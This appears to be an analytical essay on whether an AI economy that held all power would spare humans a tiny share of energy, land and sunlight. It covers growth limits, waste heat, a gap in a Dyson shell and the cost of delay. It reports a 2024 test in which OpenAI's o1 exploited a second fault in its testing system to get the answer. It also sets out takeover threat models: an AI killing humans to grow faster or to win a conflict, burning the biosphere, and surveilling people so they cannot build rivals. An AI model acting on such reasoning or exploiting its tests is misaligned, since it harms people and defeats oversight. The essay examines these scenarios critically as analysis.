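The galaxy gives off tens of billions of times more light than the Sun, but if energy use grew 1% a year, the galaxy's output would meet demand for less than twice as long as the Sun's. Halving the energy needed for everything would likewise add only 70 years at 1% growth and 35 years at 2%.

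The bottom row is also out of reach, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and nothing can travel faster than light. If a civilization settles space in all directions at a steady speed, the volume it occupies after t years is proportional to t³, which grows by a fraction 3/t each year. That is 1% in year 300, 0.1% in year 3,000 and 0.01% in year 30,000. Between years 300 and 3,000 the volume grows a thousandfold, while a demand that rises by 1% a year grows more than 400 billion-fold. Real settlement would be slower still, because the Milky Way is a thin disc, so beyond about a thousand light-years settlement could expand mostly only along the disc, and the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

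Any steady growth in physical demand eventually exceeds any finite reserve, so human needs stay bounded in the long run only if growth stops. It might stop for good reasons, as population growth now seems to be doing. Growth has to stop eventually, though, and the terms of a promise to support humans determine who must give way first.

### Per person, in total, or as a share of output

The most natural promise is a fixed amount per person, like a pension, such as 9 kilowatts and a place to live. The provider would then have to supply everything that population growth requires. When parents have a fourth child, or an upload makes its thousandth copy, other humans give up nothing. If the population grew 1% a year, a promise that at first took about a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's light would take all of it after 2,900 years. A provider who foresaw this would either refuse the promise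 or want a limit on births and copies. China's limit on births, the one-child policy of 1980 to 2015, led to forced abortions and sterilizations. Limits on copying would interfere less with people's bodies but would be hard to enforce, since someone would have to monitor what every large computer was running. The provider would also need a way to tell a copied human from an AI that claimed to be one.

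If humanity receives a fixed total, such as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, each additional person leaves less for everyone else. A fixed total is the easiest promise to make, because its size is known from the start. But shrinking each person's portion makes room for population growth only for a surprisingly short time. Going from American energy use to the decent-living minimum of about half a kilowatt per person would support nearly nineteen times as many people, and a population growing 1% a year would reach that size in under 300 years.

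Unless humanity's share is divided among families, people who have few children pay for those who have many. If each person owned a portion and had to endow children or copies out of it, fast-growing families would become poorer and the others would lose nothing, so nobody would need to restrict births. But some children would start life with almost nothing because of their great-grandparents' choices, and their neighbors would have to either let them go hungry or help them. Helping them would bring back the shared cost. Requiring parents to provide a minimum endowment for each new person would avoid this, but it would also limit reproduction, since people who couldn't afford the endowment would be unable to have children.

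If humans received a fixed share of output, their income would grow with the economy. Laine's billionaires, who give away 1% of their wealth, make a promise of this kind. At first the share would be too small on its own, since 1% of today's world output is about $140 a year for each person, so it would need a guaranteed minimum alongside it until the economy had grown. Later it could be very generous. A billionth of the Sun's output would give ten billion people 38 megawatts each, over 4,000 times what an American uses. The payer would never have to give up a larger fraction of what it has, and the human population could grow as fast as the economy without people becoming poorer.

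Once the economy has run out of nearby room, however, it can grow only as fast as its frontier allows, and a population that wants to keep its standard of living can grow no faster. In year 3,000 of settlement, that limit is 0.1% a year, which is enough for each couple to have an average of 2.06 surviving children if a generation is thirty years.

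## When would the AI economy be large enough for the human share to be tiny?

In 2025 the human share of the world's energy was close to 100%. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity that year, an average of 55 gigawatts, and that data centers built for AI used about a third of it. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy, more than 360 times as much as all data centers, according to figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The human share can become tiny only after the AI economy has doubled many times, so the date depends on how many doublings are needed and how long each one takes.

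### Counting the doublings

Growing from 55 gigawatts to 20 terawatts takes eight and a half doublings, and growing another hundredfold brings the total to about fifteen. A different starting figure would change these counts only slightly. The Energy Institute puts data-center use at 788 TWh a year, partly because it counts cryptocurrency mining, and starting there would remove less than one doubling. Starting from AI data centers alone would add between one and two. A full AI economy would also include robots, mines and factories, which barely exist in automated form today.

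| Energy the AI economy uses | Doublings from 55 gigawatts | At four years each | At one year each | At three months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the electricity the world generates now (3.6 TW) | 6.0 | 24 years | 6 years | 1.5 years |
| All the energy people use now (20 TW) | 8.5 | 34 years | 8.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 times that (2,000 TW) | 15.2 | 61 years | 15 years | 3.8 years |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth (170,000 TW) | 21.5 | 86 years | 22 years | 5.4 years |
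| 100 times the sunlight reaching Earth | 28.2 | 113 years | 28 years | 7 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 52.6 | 210 years | 53 years | 13 years |

Doubling every four years is close to the present pace. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, a rate that would double their use in about 4.4 years. AI data centers used 50% more, which would double their use in under two years. The IEA expects total data center use to grow slightly more slowly than it did in 2025, reaching 950 TWh by 2030, because memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are in short supply. These forecasts are for an industry built by human workers, so they don't cover an economy that builds its own workforce.

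### How fast could an automated economy double?

The most detailed estimate for such an economy comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from every other, along with data on the equipment each industry owns. Steelmakers, for example, need electricity from power companies, which in turn need steel. Binder adds the robots and chips that would replace workers, assumes that all output goes into building more capacity, and calculates how fast the industries could expand together. Binder finds that the economy would double about once a year, using 2017 production methods and no new inventions.

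People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. When an economy builds its own workers, there is reason to reinvest far more of its output.

His longer calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds complications one at a time. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Construction delays, poorer ores and a switch toward renewable power bring it to 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. If owners also consume part of the output, the doubling time becomes 1.2 to 2.2 years.

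Reaching that pace would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. So the early years would look more like the table's four-year column, and the one-year column would apply only later.

The evidence for a three-month doubling is much weaker. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five or six months. The supply of machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Doubling every three months would require much better production methods. AI might invent them, but nobody can estimate how fast they would be from today's industrial statistics.

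Binder's tables also can't show whether any of this will happen, because they assume AI that can do every necessary job, and owners and governments that let it. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth.

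### The years when the share is large

The human share would stay large for several of these doublings. When the AI economy used 20 terawatts, ten billion people using the decent-living minimum of about half a kilowatt each would account for 19% of all energy use. If they lived like Americans, at 9 kilowatts each, they would account for 82%.

Binder measures physical output instead of energy and finds something similar. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. If output followed his path for electricity, quadrupling in six years and then doubling every year, it would reach ten times today's level after a little over seven years. All of it would then have to go to people to meet that standard. By about year 14, output would be a thousand times today's, and the same standard would take 1% of it.

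In the meantime, a power station could either supply homes or help build more machines. Supporting people well would slow the growth that is supposed to make supporting them easy, so a promise that looks easy to keep in year 20 could be a serious burden in year 5. People could also be poor in those early years while the machines multiplied, even if someone had sincerely promised to look after them later.

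### The limit set by heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer. Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square meter of Earth's surface, compared with the roughly 240 watts per square meter that the planet absorbs from the Sun. An economy using 100 times as much energy would add about 4 watts per square meter, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by around 3°C.

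Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, calculates that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, roughly its historical rate, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. By his formula, this happens at around 13,000 times today's energy use. An economy that started at today's energy use and doubled it every year would get there in less than 14 years. Murphy, a physicist, uses the calculation to argue that such growth can't continue, and he expects it to stop long before heat becomes a problem. His estimate of present waste heat, 0.1 watts per square meter, looks larger than estimates averaged over Earth's whole surface because he divides by the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, a quarter of that surface.

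Economists have studied the same limit. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* adds damage from waste heat to a standard growth model and finds that growth lasts only if someone deals with the heat. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, published in *PLoS ONE*, finds that heat might limit growth within a few hundred years or might never do so, depending on which plausible assumptions the model uses. Innovation can delay the limit by producing more from each unit of energy. But this doesn't help the small-share argument when shares are measured in energy, because the human share of energy stays the same if the economy grows without using more of it.

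The table shows the trade-off for an AI economy that stays on Earth and gets its energy from fusion, fission or collectors in space. The shares are for ten billion people.

| Energy the AI economy uses on Earth | Heat it adds per square meter | Human share at the decent-living minimum | Human share at American energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.04 watts | 19% | 82% |
| 500 TW | 1 watt | 1% | 15% |
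| 2,000 TW | 4 watts | 0.2% | 4% |
| 9,000 TW | 18 watts | 0.05% | 1% |

If people live like Americans, the human share won't fall to 1% until the AI economy heats the planet more than four times as much as doubling carbon dioxide would. If a provider offered people only the minimum, their share could become tiny with much less heating. People who ate food from farms would still need about 18% of Earth's land, however much energy the AI economy used.

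Solar panels in a desert would add heat because they are darker than the sand and absorb sunlight that it would have reflected. If the sand reflects 35% of the light and the panels reflect 10%, panels that turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity absorb about 1.25 extra watts for every watt they generate. Panels floating on the sea, which is already dark, would add almost no heat. Space is a bigger difficulty, because generating 2,000 terawatts would take about 55 million square kilometers of these panels, more than a third of Earth's land or about 15% of its oceans.

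Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold. That would be about 60,000 terawatts, around a third of the sunlight reaching the planet. It is hard to see how forests, farms and people could continue as they do now if the economy used that much sunlight.

### Ways around the heat

More efficient machines would reduce an AI economy's waste heat less than one might expect. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that waste heat rises in strict proportion to the scale and speed of computing. This holds for a given chip, but chips and software keep improving. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Data centers still used more electricity, because people ran many more tasks and harder ones. A growing AI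 economy would probably also use its efficiency gains to do more computing.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air would let more heat escape. Returning to the level before the Industrial Revolution would make room for about 2.4 watts per square meter, or 1,200 terawatts, of waste heat. Blocking sunlight would also make room. Blocking about 1.7% of it would cancel the heat from 2,000 terawatts, and canceling the heat from 9,000 terawatts would require blocking over 7%. Somebody would have to keep the shade working for as long as the machines ran, because the planet would warm quickly if it failed.

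The AI economy could also put most of its industry off Earth. Factories on the Moon or in orbit would radiate their heat into space without warming Earth. Forethought estimates that solar power in space could increase energy capture by another factor of a billion.

Expanding into space would also take time. Suppose an industry that could copy itself started on the Moon with 1 gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It would have to double 23 times to reach 9,000 terawatts, which would take 23 years if it doubled every year. Nobody has built even a small industry of this kind, and it might double more slowly in space than on Earth at first, because any parts it couldn't make would have to be shipped from Earth.

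Once most industry is in space, the AI economy could leave the whole Earth alone by giving up a small share of its energy. When it used 100 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, leaving people all of that sunlight would take about 1% of the combined total. This is the fifth row of the first table, 28 doublings from today's data centers. Doing so would be much more generous than giving people 9 kilowatts each, and would take a small share only after about eleven more doublings than American living standards would require. An AI economy could therefore be rich enough to feed everyone easily and still have to give up a large share of its energy to leave Earth as it is.

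### Share of energy and share of market value

The human share of market value can be very different from the human share of energy. If machines make a thousand times as many chips and the price of a chip falls 500-fold, the total market value of the chips only doubles. Human care and beachfront land, which machines can't multiply, become expensive by comparison. So people's purchases could make up half of the economy's market value even if people used a thousandth of its energy. For this reason, Binder measures growth in physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP.

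Restrepo's model, in which wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace the worker, gives a rough idea of when labor's share of output would fall. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers perform 10^21 operations a second. By his range for the human brain, ten billion brains would perform between 10^26 and 10^28. Labor's share falls to half once machines match that total, which takes 17 to 23 doublings of computing power from the 2023 level, and to 1% after about seven more. A few of those doublings have probably happened since. Computing power doubles faster than the electricity it uses because chips keep improving. The formula applies only once AI can do all the work that growth depends on.

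How the human share shrinks depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, total wages rise smoothly as machines take over one kind of work after another. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is how soon AI learns each skill, wages move in jumps. Workers whose skills AI can't yet copy may earn a large premium, which disappears when AI learns the last of those skills. Labor's share could therefore still be large shortly before it collapses.

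Labor's share can also become tiny while people don't have enough to live on, because Restrepo's guarantee about total wages doesn't hold if energy is scarce too. Suppose workers then earned only enough to buy the electricity their replacements would use. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says a current AI server performs about 3 × 10^16 operations a second on 12 kilowatts. It also uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second may be enough to match a brain. At those figures, replacing someone who works 2,000 hours a year would take about 90 watts, averaged over the year, which is less than a fifth of the decent-living minimum. At 10^18 operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range, it would take about 90 kilowatts, ten times what an American uses.

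These figures leave out the cost of building the servers, which would raise the wage, and future improvements in chips, which would lower it. The thousandfold uncertainty is too large for anyone to rely on wages.

The human share of income includes what people earn from owning machines as well as their wages. If humans owned all the machines, they would receive all the income, even if wages were only a trillionth of it. They could then spend a tiny fraction on themselves and reinvest the rest. Their consumption would be a tiny share of output because they had chosen to save, and they could later choose to consume more.

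Murphy doubts that the human share of market value could become tiny in an economy whose energy use had stopped growing. If physical goods made up half of such an economy, and total output kept growing by 2.3% a year through services that use no extra resources, physical goods would fall to 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then be almost free, which Murphy finds absurd because one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

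Farming partly answers Murphy's argument. Nobody can live without food, yet farms produce only about 1% of American output, and no one has cornered the supply because many farmers compete and can grow more when prices rise. His argument is stronger for things whose supply nobody can increase, such as land on Earth or the sunlight that falls on it, if people have to bid against the AI economy for them.

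## What would the AI economy give up by leaving humans their share?

When the supply of something is fixed, the AI economy has to do without everything people keep, including what they don't use. If humanity kept all the sunlight that reaches Earth and everyone used as much energy as the average American, people would use about 90 terawatts, but the AI economy would go without 170,000 terawatts of light.

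### What one hectare is worth

A hectare of ordinary farmland, a square 100 meters on a side, grows enough calories for about 15 people at the world's average wheat yield. With solar panels over half of it and gaps between the rows, the same hectare would generate an average of about 185 kilowatts over the year, enough to run 15 AI servers of the kind Binder describes. Those servers could do the work of about 2,000 full-time employees if matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, but only two if it takes 10^18.

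Whether people could afford the field depends on where in that range the true figure falls. Fifteen people could outbid two workers' worth of computing, but not 2,000 workers' worth. Yudkowsky compares people who are outbid this way to horses after cars arrived. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer always worth the hay it ate.

The servers' output overstates what the land is worth, because the owner also has to pay for the panels and the servers. That expense shrinks as machines get better at making both. While there is still empty desert, the AI economy can put its panels there, so by leaving the wheat field to humans, it gives up only the difference in value between a good site and a slightly worse one. It gives up the land's full value only when it has run out of other sites.

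If chips become a thousand times more efficient, the hectare will still feed 15 people, who eat as much as before, but keeping it under wheat will mean giving up a thousand times as much computing. People will be using no more land, but the AI economy will give up more by leaving it to them because it could do more with it.

The output an AI economy gives up by leaving humans a reserve of land can keep growing while becoming a trivial fraction of the total. The 27 million square kilometers that would supply ten billion people with a decent life could instead hold solar panels generating about 500 terawatts. Taking that land would give an AI economy running on 2,000 terawatts a quarter more energy, but it would add only about one part in 760 billion for an economy using the Sun's whole output. When people disagree about whether the reserve is a small sacrifice, often some are looking at the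 absolute amount and others at the fraction.

### A gap in the Dyson shell

A Dyson shell is a hypothetical mass of solar collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. Without a gap in it, Earth would go dark. Yudkowsky calculates what a gap would cost by treating Earth as a disc and dividing its area by that of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit. In meters, that is

(6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

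or about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky's point is that an indifferent AI, one that gives no weight to what happens to humans, would still be slightly better off without the gap, however small the fraction.

In absolute terms, the AI economy would give up an enormous amount. A fifth of Earth's sunlight, converted to electricity, could power enough of today's AI chips to run the equivalent of between 85 billion and 85 trillion human brains, depending on how much computing it takes to match a brain.

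The figure of 4.5 × 10^-10 counts only the light that hits Earth, and the hole in the shell might have to be much bigger than that figure implies. For people on Earth to see the whole face of the Sun, nothing can stand between that face and the planet. If the collectors were halfway to the Sun, the hole would have to be about 700,000 kilometers across, or around five millionths of the shell's area. Most of the light going through it would miss Earth, and a second layer of collectors farther out could catch it. Without that layer, the AI economy would lose about 12,000 times as much light as Yudkowsky's figure, but still only about five millionths of the Sun's output.

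A gap in the shell also wouldn't be enough to keep Earth habitable. The shell would have to radiate nearly all the energy it captures as heat. If the collectors were closer to the Sun than Earth is and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now receives in sunlight, on top of the daylight coming through the gap. Earth would then be far too hot for people. To prevent this, the builders would have to point their radiators away from Earth. That seems to require few resources, but it is an extra step they would have to choose to take.

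The calculation also assumes that the Sun stays intact. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that a sufficiently advanced AI would turn at least half of it into computers, fuel and other machinery, probably within 10,000 years. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and the physical limits on computing speed and memory rise with a computer's mass and energy. Leaving people their sunlight would then mean leaving the Sun intact, and the AI economy might give up less by replacing the sunlight. Fusion reactors would need about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second to light Earth as brightly as the Sun does, if all the energy became light and all the light hit Earth. Over five billion years, they would use about two parts in 100 billion of the Sun's mass.

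### The cost of delay

Sparing humans would also slow the AI economy down, and it could lose more from the delay than from the resources that people use. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that an AI could increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth by killing humans. He attributes the biggest part of this gain to speed. Industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect, and he thinks keeping Earth livable would delay that growth by "more like a month than a year".

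Ryan Greenblatt gives a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that AI systems would give up well below one billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and neither he nor Christiano shows how he arrived at a month.

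It is easier to check how much a month is worth. A month's delay matters in the very long run because space is expanding ever faster, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The long-run reachable resources are all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at galaxies now 16.5 billion light-years away, for something that leaves today at the speed of light. There are about 20 billion galaxies within that distance. A light signal that leaves a year later falls one light-year short, measured in today's distances. When a sphere's radius shrinks by a small fraction, its volume shrinks by three times that fraction, so a year's delay costs

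3 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

of the reachable volume. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. Spacecraft slower than light would reach fewer galaxies, but a year's delay would cost them nearly the same proportion, down to about 2% of light speed. Stars also burn fuel during the wait, although the Sun uses up only about one part in 100 billion of its mass each year.

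At Ord's rate, a month's delay puts 1.7 × 10^-11 of the reachable universe out of reach, which is inside Christiano's range and about sixty times less than Greenblatt's billionth. Losing a billionth would take five years. In absolute terms, a month's loss is about a quarter of a galaxy, or roughly three stars for every person now alive. Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush, because waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion. All of this depends on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate, which is the standard view among cosmologists but, as Ord says, not settled.

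The one-month delay that Christiano and Greenblatt suggest may be too optimistic at the growth rates discussed so far. If the AI economy protected Earth by moving its industry into space at a thousandth of the size it could have reached by using up the planet first, it would need ten more doublings to catch up. At Binder's rate of about one doubling a year, that would take about ten years, and the economy would lose two billionths of the galaxies it could have reached, more than Greenblatt allows. Even if the economy doubled every month, the delay would be ten months. A one-month delay therefore requires either much faster growth than Binder finds or a smaller sacrifice than this one. Christiano says the delay would be hours or days if change were as rapid as people at Soares's institute expect.

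The AI's patience matters more than the length of the delay. Counting galaxies measures the loss only for an AI that cares as much about ten billion years from now as about tomorrow, and is sure to survive until then. The table adds two other measures. One assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a disaster destroys the AI economy before it has spread to other stars. The other assumes an AI that values anything 1% less for each year it has to wait.

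| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Loss with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of disaster | Loss for an AI that discounts by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 10^-12 | 5 × 10^-7 | 0.005% |
| One month | 1.7 × 10^-11 | 8 × 10^-6 | 0.08% |
| One year | 2 × 10^-10 | 10^-4 | 1% |
| Ten years | 2 × 10^-9 | 10^-3 | 10% |

Even the small yearly risk makes the loss from a month's delay about half a million times larger than the lost galaxies alone do, though the risk could instead favor delay if a slower, more careful expansion were safer. An AI that discounted by 1% a year, which is less than most economists assume for people, would lose nearly a thousandth of everything it cared about by waiting a month, so the famous tiny estimates of the loss are right only for an extremely patient AI.

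Greenblatt recognizes this, and says that extremely small amounts of concern for humans might not be enough if an AI would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. By the arithmetic above, an AI that discounts by more than about 0.0012% a year would lose more than one part in a million. He adds that impatient AI systems would have less reason to seize power, especially if a takeover was slow, and more reason to accept a deal with humans. Rivalry between AI systems would also increase the losses from delay, since any system that fell behind could lose resources to the others.

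Soares adds that an AI could burn living things for fuel, which would let it build its spacecraft slightly sooner and reach a few more galaxies. All life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning it would release roughly as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in a day and a half, or about thirty years of humanity's present energy use. That could be useful to an AI economy still short of power, though coal contains far more energy. Once the economy was capturing most of Earth's sunlight, burning the biosphere would save it a day or two at most. Christiano calls this gain a rounding error next to what the AI would give up by keeping Earth livable, and these figures support him.

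### Earth, shelters or uploads

Greenblatt compares the share of the AI's resources that three ways of keeping humans alive would take. Preserving Earth would take the most, though he thinks it would probably still be less than a billionth. Keeping people's bodies alive without preserving Earth would take less. Keeping people only as uploads could take about a trillionth, or even less.

Preserving Earth would leave people their seas, forests and weather, and the sunlight that sustains them. It would also deny the AI economy about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets. That loss would matter less if the aim were a Dyson shell of solar collectors, because Mercury alone has enough material for nearly 8 kilograms per square meter of shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Losing Earth's material would be a large loss to an economy still confined to the inner solar system, but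 a small one to an economy that had spread to other stars.

In the version where the AI gives up less, it might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in a shelter. Ten billion people at the decent-living minimum, eating food grown under lamps, would need about 55 terawatts. That is more than twice what humanity uses now, but about 1/3,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Everybody could have the floor space, clean water, clothes and healthcare on the decent-living list, but they would lose every wild place, the sky and everywhere they had ever lived, and they would depend on machines for air.

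Uploads would use the fewest resources of any option only if computers become much more efficient. Ten billion uploads running at the brain's 20 watts would use 200 gigawatts, about four times as much as today's data centers. If the brain's computing power matches the highest estimate, each upload would need about 400 kilowatts on the AI servers Binder describes. The total would be 4,000 terawatts, far more than it would take to keep the same people in shelters. If most of the loss comes from delay, Greenblatt's trillionth also allows less than two days to scan everybody.

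Storing an upload without running it would use almost no power, and whoever held the brain scans could say that nobody had been lost. Running uploads at a thousandth of normal speed would cut the power a thousandfold, but each year of an upload's experience would then take a thousand years. An upload could also run in an empty virtual room without friends, children, or any way to leave or to stop. Greenblatt has a stricter standard. He counts it as death if an AI scans and uploads people who would object to it on reflection, or changes them against their will into someone very different. But an AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its output might define survival differently.

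A good life as an upload needn't take much more energy. If each of ten billion uploads ran on hardware as efficient as the brain and had 9 kilowatts for a rich virtual world and everything else it wanted, together they would use 90 terawatts, the same as ten billion Americans and about a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's output. But the small-share argument shows only that some form of human survival takes few resources. Somebody who keeps humans alive because it takes almost nothing may well choose the form that takes the least, and the least demanding forms leave out nearly everything that makes a life good.

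### Guarding against the humans

Leaving people alive could also be dangerous for the AI. Soares points out that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people alone did not. He thinks an AI would find it much easier to take humans apart for materials than to watch them closely enough to stop them from ever building a competitor, especially since they would try to evade its surveillance.

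A commenter replied that watching humans would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The commenter argued that several superintelligent police for every human, who could also look after the humans' home and run its machinery, would use little energy compared with human bodies. Christiano agrees that a very powerful AI could almost ignore the resources this would take. He thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

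The commenter must have better chips in mind than today's. If each guard needed 10^15 operations a second, it would use about 400 watts on a current AI server, so ten guards would use 4 kilowatts, forty times as much as the body of the person they guarded. With hardware as efficient as the brain, ten guards would use 200 watts. Even on today's chips, guarding ten billion people would take only 40 terawatts, about a tenth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. If each guard needed as much computation as the highest estimates for the brain, it would take a thousand times more power, about a quarter of what the AI would give up by leaving the gap in the Dyson shell. Soares is probably right that killing people would be easier than guarding them, but the difference is very small for an AI that can use the Sun's output.

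At first, guarding against humans would take more than a small share of an AI economy's output. An economy running on 20 terawatts couldn't use 40 to watch every person. It could save most of that energy by controlling the few factories able to make advanced chips and watching the computers that already exist. But that would require physical control over places that humans still defended, at a time when they might be able to shut the AI down. Christiano says that killing most people could be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, and that this is especially plausible if the AI is weak.

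## If the cost is tiny, would it be paid?

Suppose that AI systems hold all effective power, and that leaving people a livable Earth would take less than a billionth of everything the AI systems could ever own. Whether people kept the Earth would then depend on the AI systems' goals.

### Arnault's $77

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, Arnault doesn't hand over the $77, though he can afford it. He can also afford a $77 cookie, but he would buy one only if he wanted it, so we can predict almost nothing about what he will buy from his wealth alone. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault gave away his $170 billion in lots of $77, he could pay for about 2.2 billion things, but there are far more than 2.2 billion ways to spend $77, so he would probably miss any particular one.

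Yudkowsky is replying only to the claim that superintelligences will leave humanity alone because the solar system is big, even if nobody has managed to make them care about people. His reply therefore applies only to an indifferent AI and leaves open whether an AI might care a little.

Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, criticized the choice of Arnault. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is 1.3 million times $77. Another proposed a closer analogy, in which you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and expanded it until it made $170 billion a year. You now ask him for a pension of $77 a year so that you don't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree.

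Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that an AI might prefer other causes to humanity, such as helping earlier generations of AI that it thought more deserving. But eight billion people already live on a planet that the AI could use, which makes them harder to overlook than most other causes. The AI would therefore be likely to consider what happens to them, though it might not decide in their favor.

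An AI might also leave people alone because it didn't want much for itself. Yudkowsky doubts that every AI would be like this. If an AI ran off to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. AI companies also train their systems to solve hard problems, which rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a program that a fault had kept from starting. The model found a second fault in the testing system, started the program and got it to print the answer. Even if most AI systems were content with a few gigawatts, the others could take the rest of the sunlight.

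### Could people pay for it?

People might be able to buy their sunlight instead of asking for it. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
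| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each country takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both countries therefore gain if Sylvania sells hot dogs for two buns each. Freedonia spends 8 hours making 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 hot dogs, which would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and gets buns that would have taken it 20 hours to make.

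Sylvania still gains from trade however far ahead Freedonia gets. If Freedonia's workers became a thousand times faster at making both goods, the price could stay at two buns and Sylvania would still save five hours. But the example assumes that Sylvania keeps its workers and land. Freedonia's workers could now make far more on that land than Sylvania's can, and comparative advantage gives Freedonia no reason not to take it. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but often found the land more valuable than the trade.

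*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses made-up numbers to compare what an AI would gain by trading with a person and by taking the person's energy. The person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, the person gets them for half the energy needed to make them, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. The AI gains 10 joules by trading, but taking the person's 10,000 joules would gain it a thousand times as much, enough to make 500 videos.

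If people had secure property rights, someone who owned the 10,000 joules could sell them to the AI for up to 2,000 hamburgers and live well without working. Someone who owned no energy would have to buy it, outbidding an AI that could make 500 videos with the energy a person needs to make one. Trade can make people rich if they own something the AI would buy, but it doesn't protect people who have only their labor from poverty.

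More hopeful economists emphasize that computing power is limited. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that time limits humans and computing power limits AI, and that this difference is large enough to keep humans in work. That is a good reason to expect some jobs to remain while computing power is scarce, but not to expect them to pay a living wage. According to the discussion of *agi will not make labor worthless*, about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, although comparative advantage applies to them too.

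*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes a more hopeful writer who concedes that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI owners or limiting the energy AI can use. The article notes that this argument relies on governments rather than comparative advantage. Governments couldn't tax or limit AI systems that held all the power.

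A critic of Yudkowsky on LessWrong asked why he assumed an AI would lose nothing by taking people's resources. People can fight, and an AI might find it easier to compromise with them than to defeat them. This gives humans a reason to make deals early, because an AI that has already won has much less reason to compromise.

### Horses after the car

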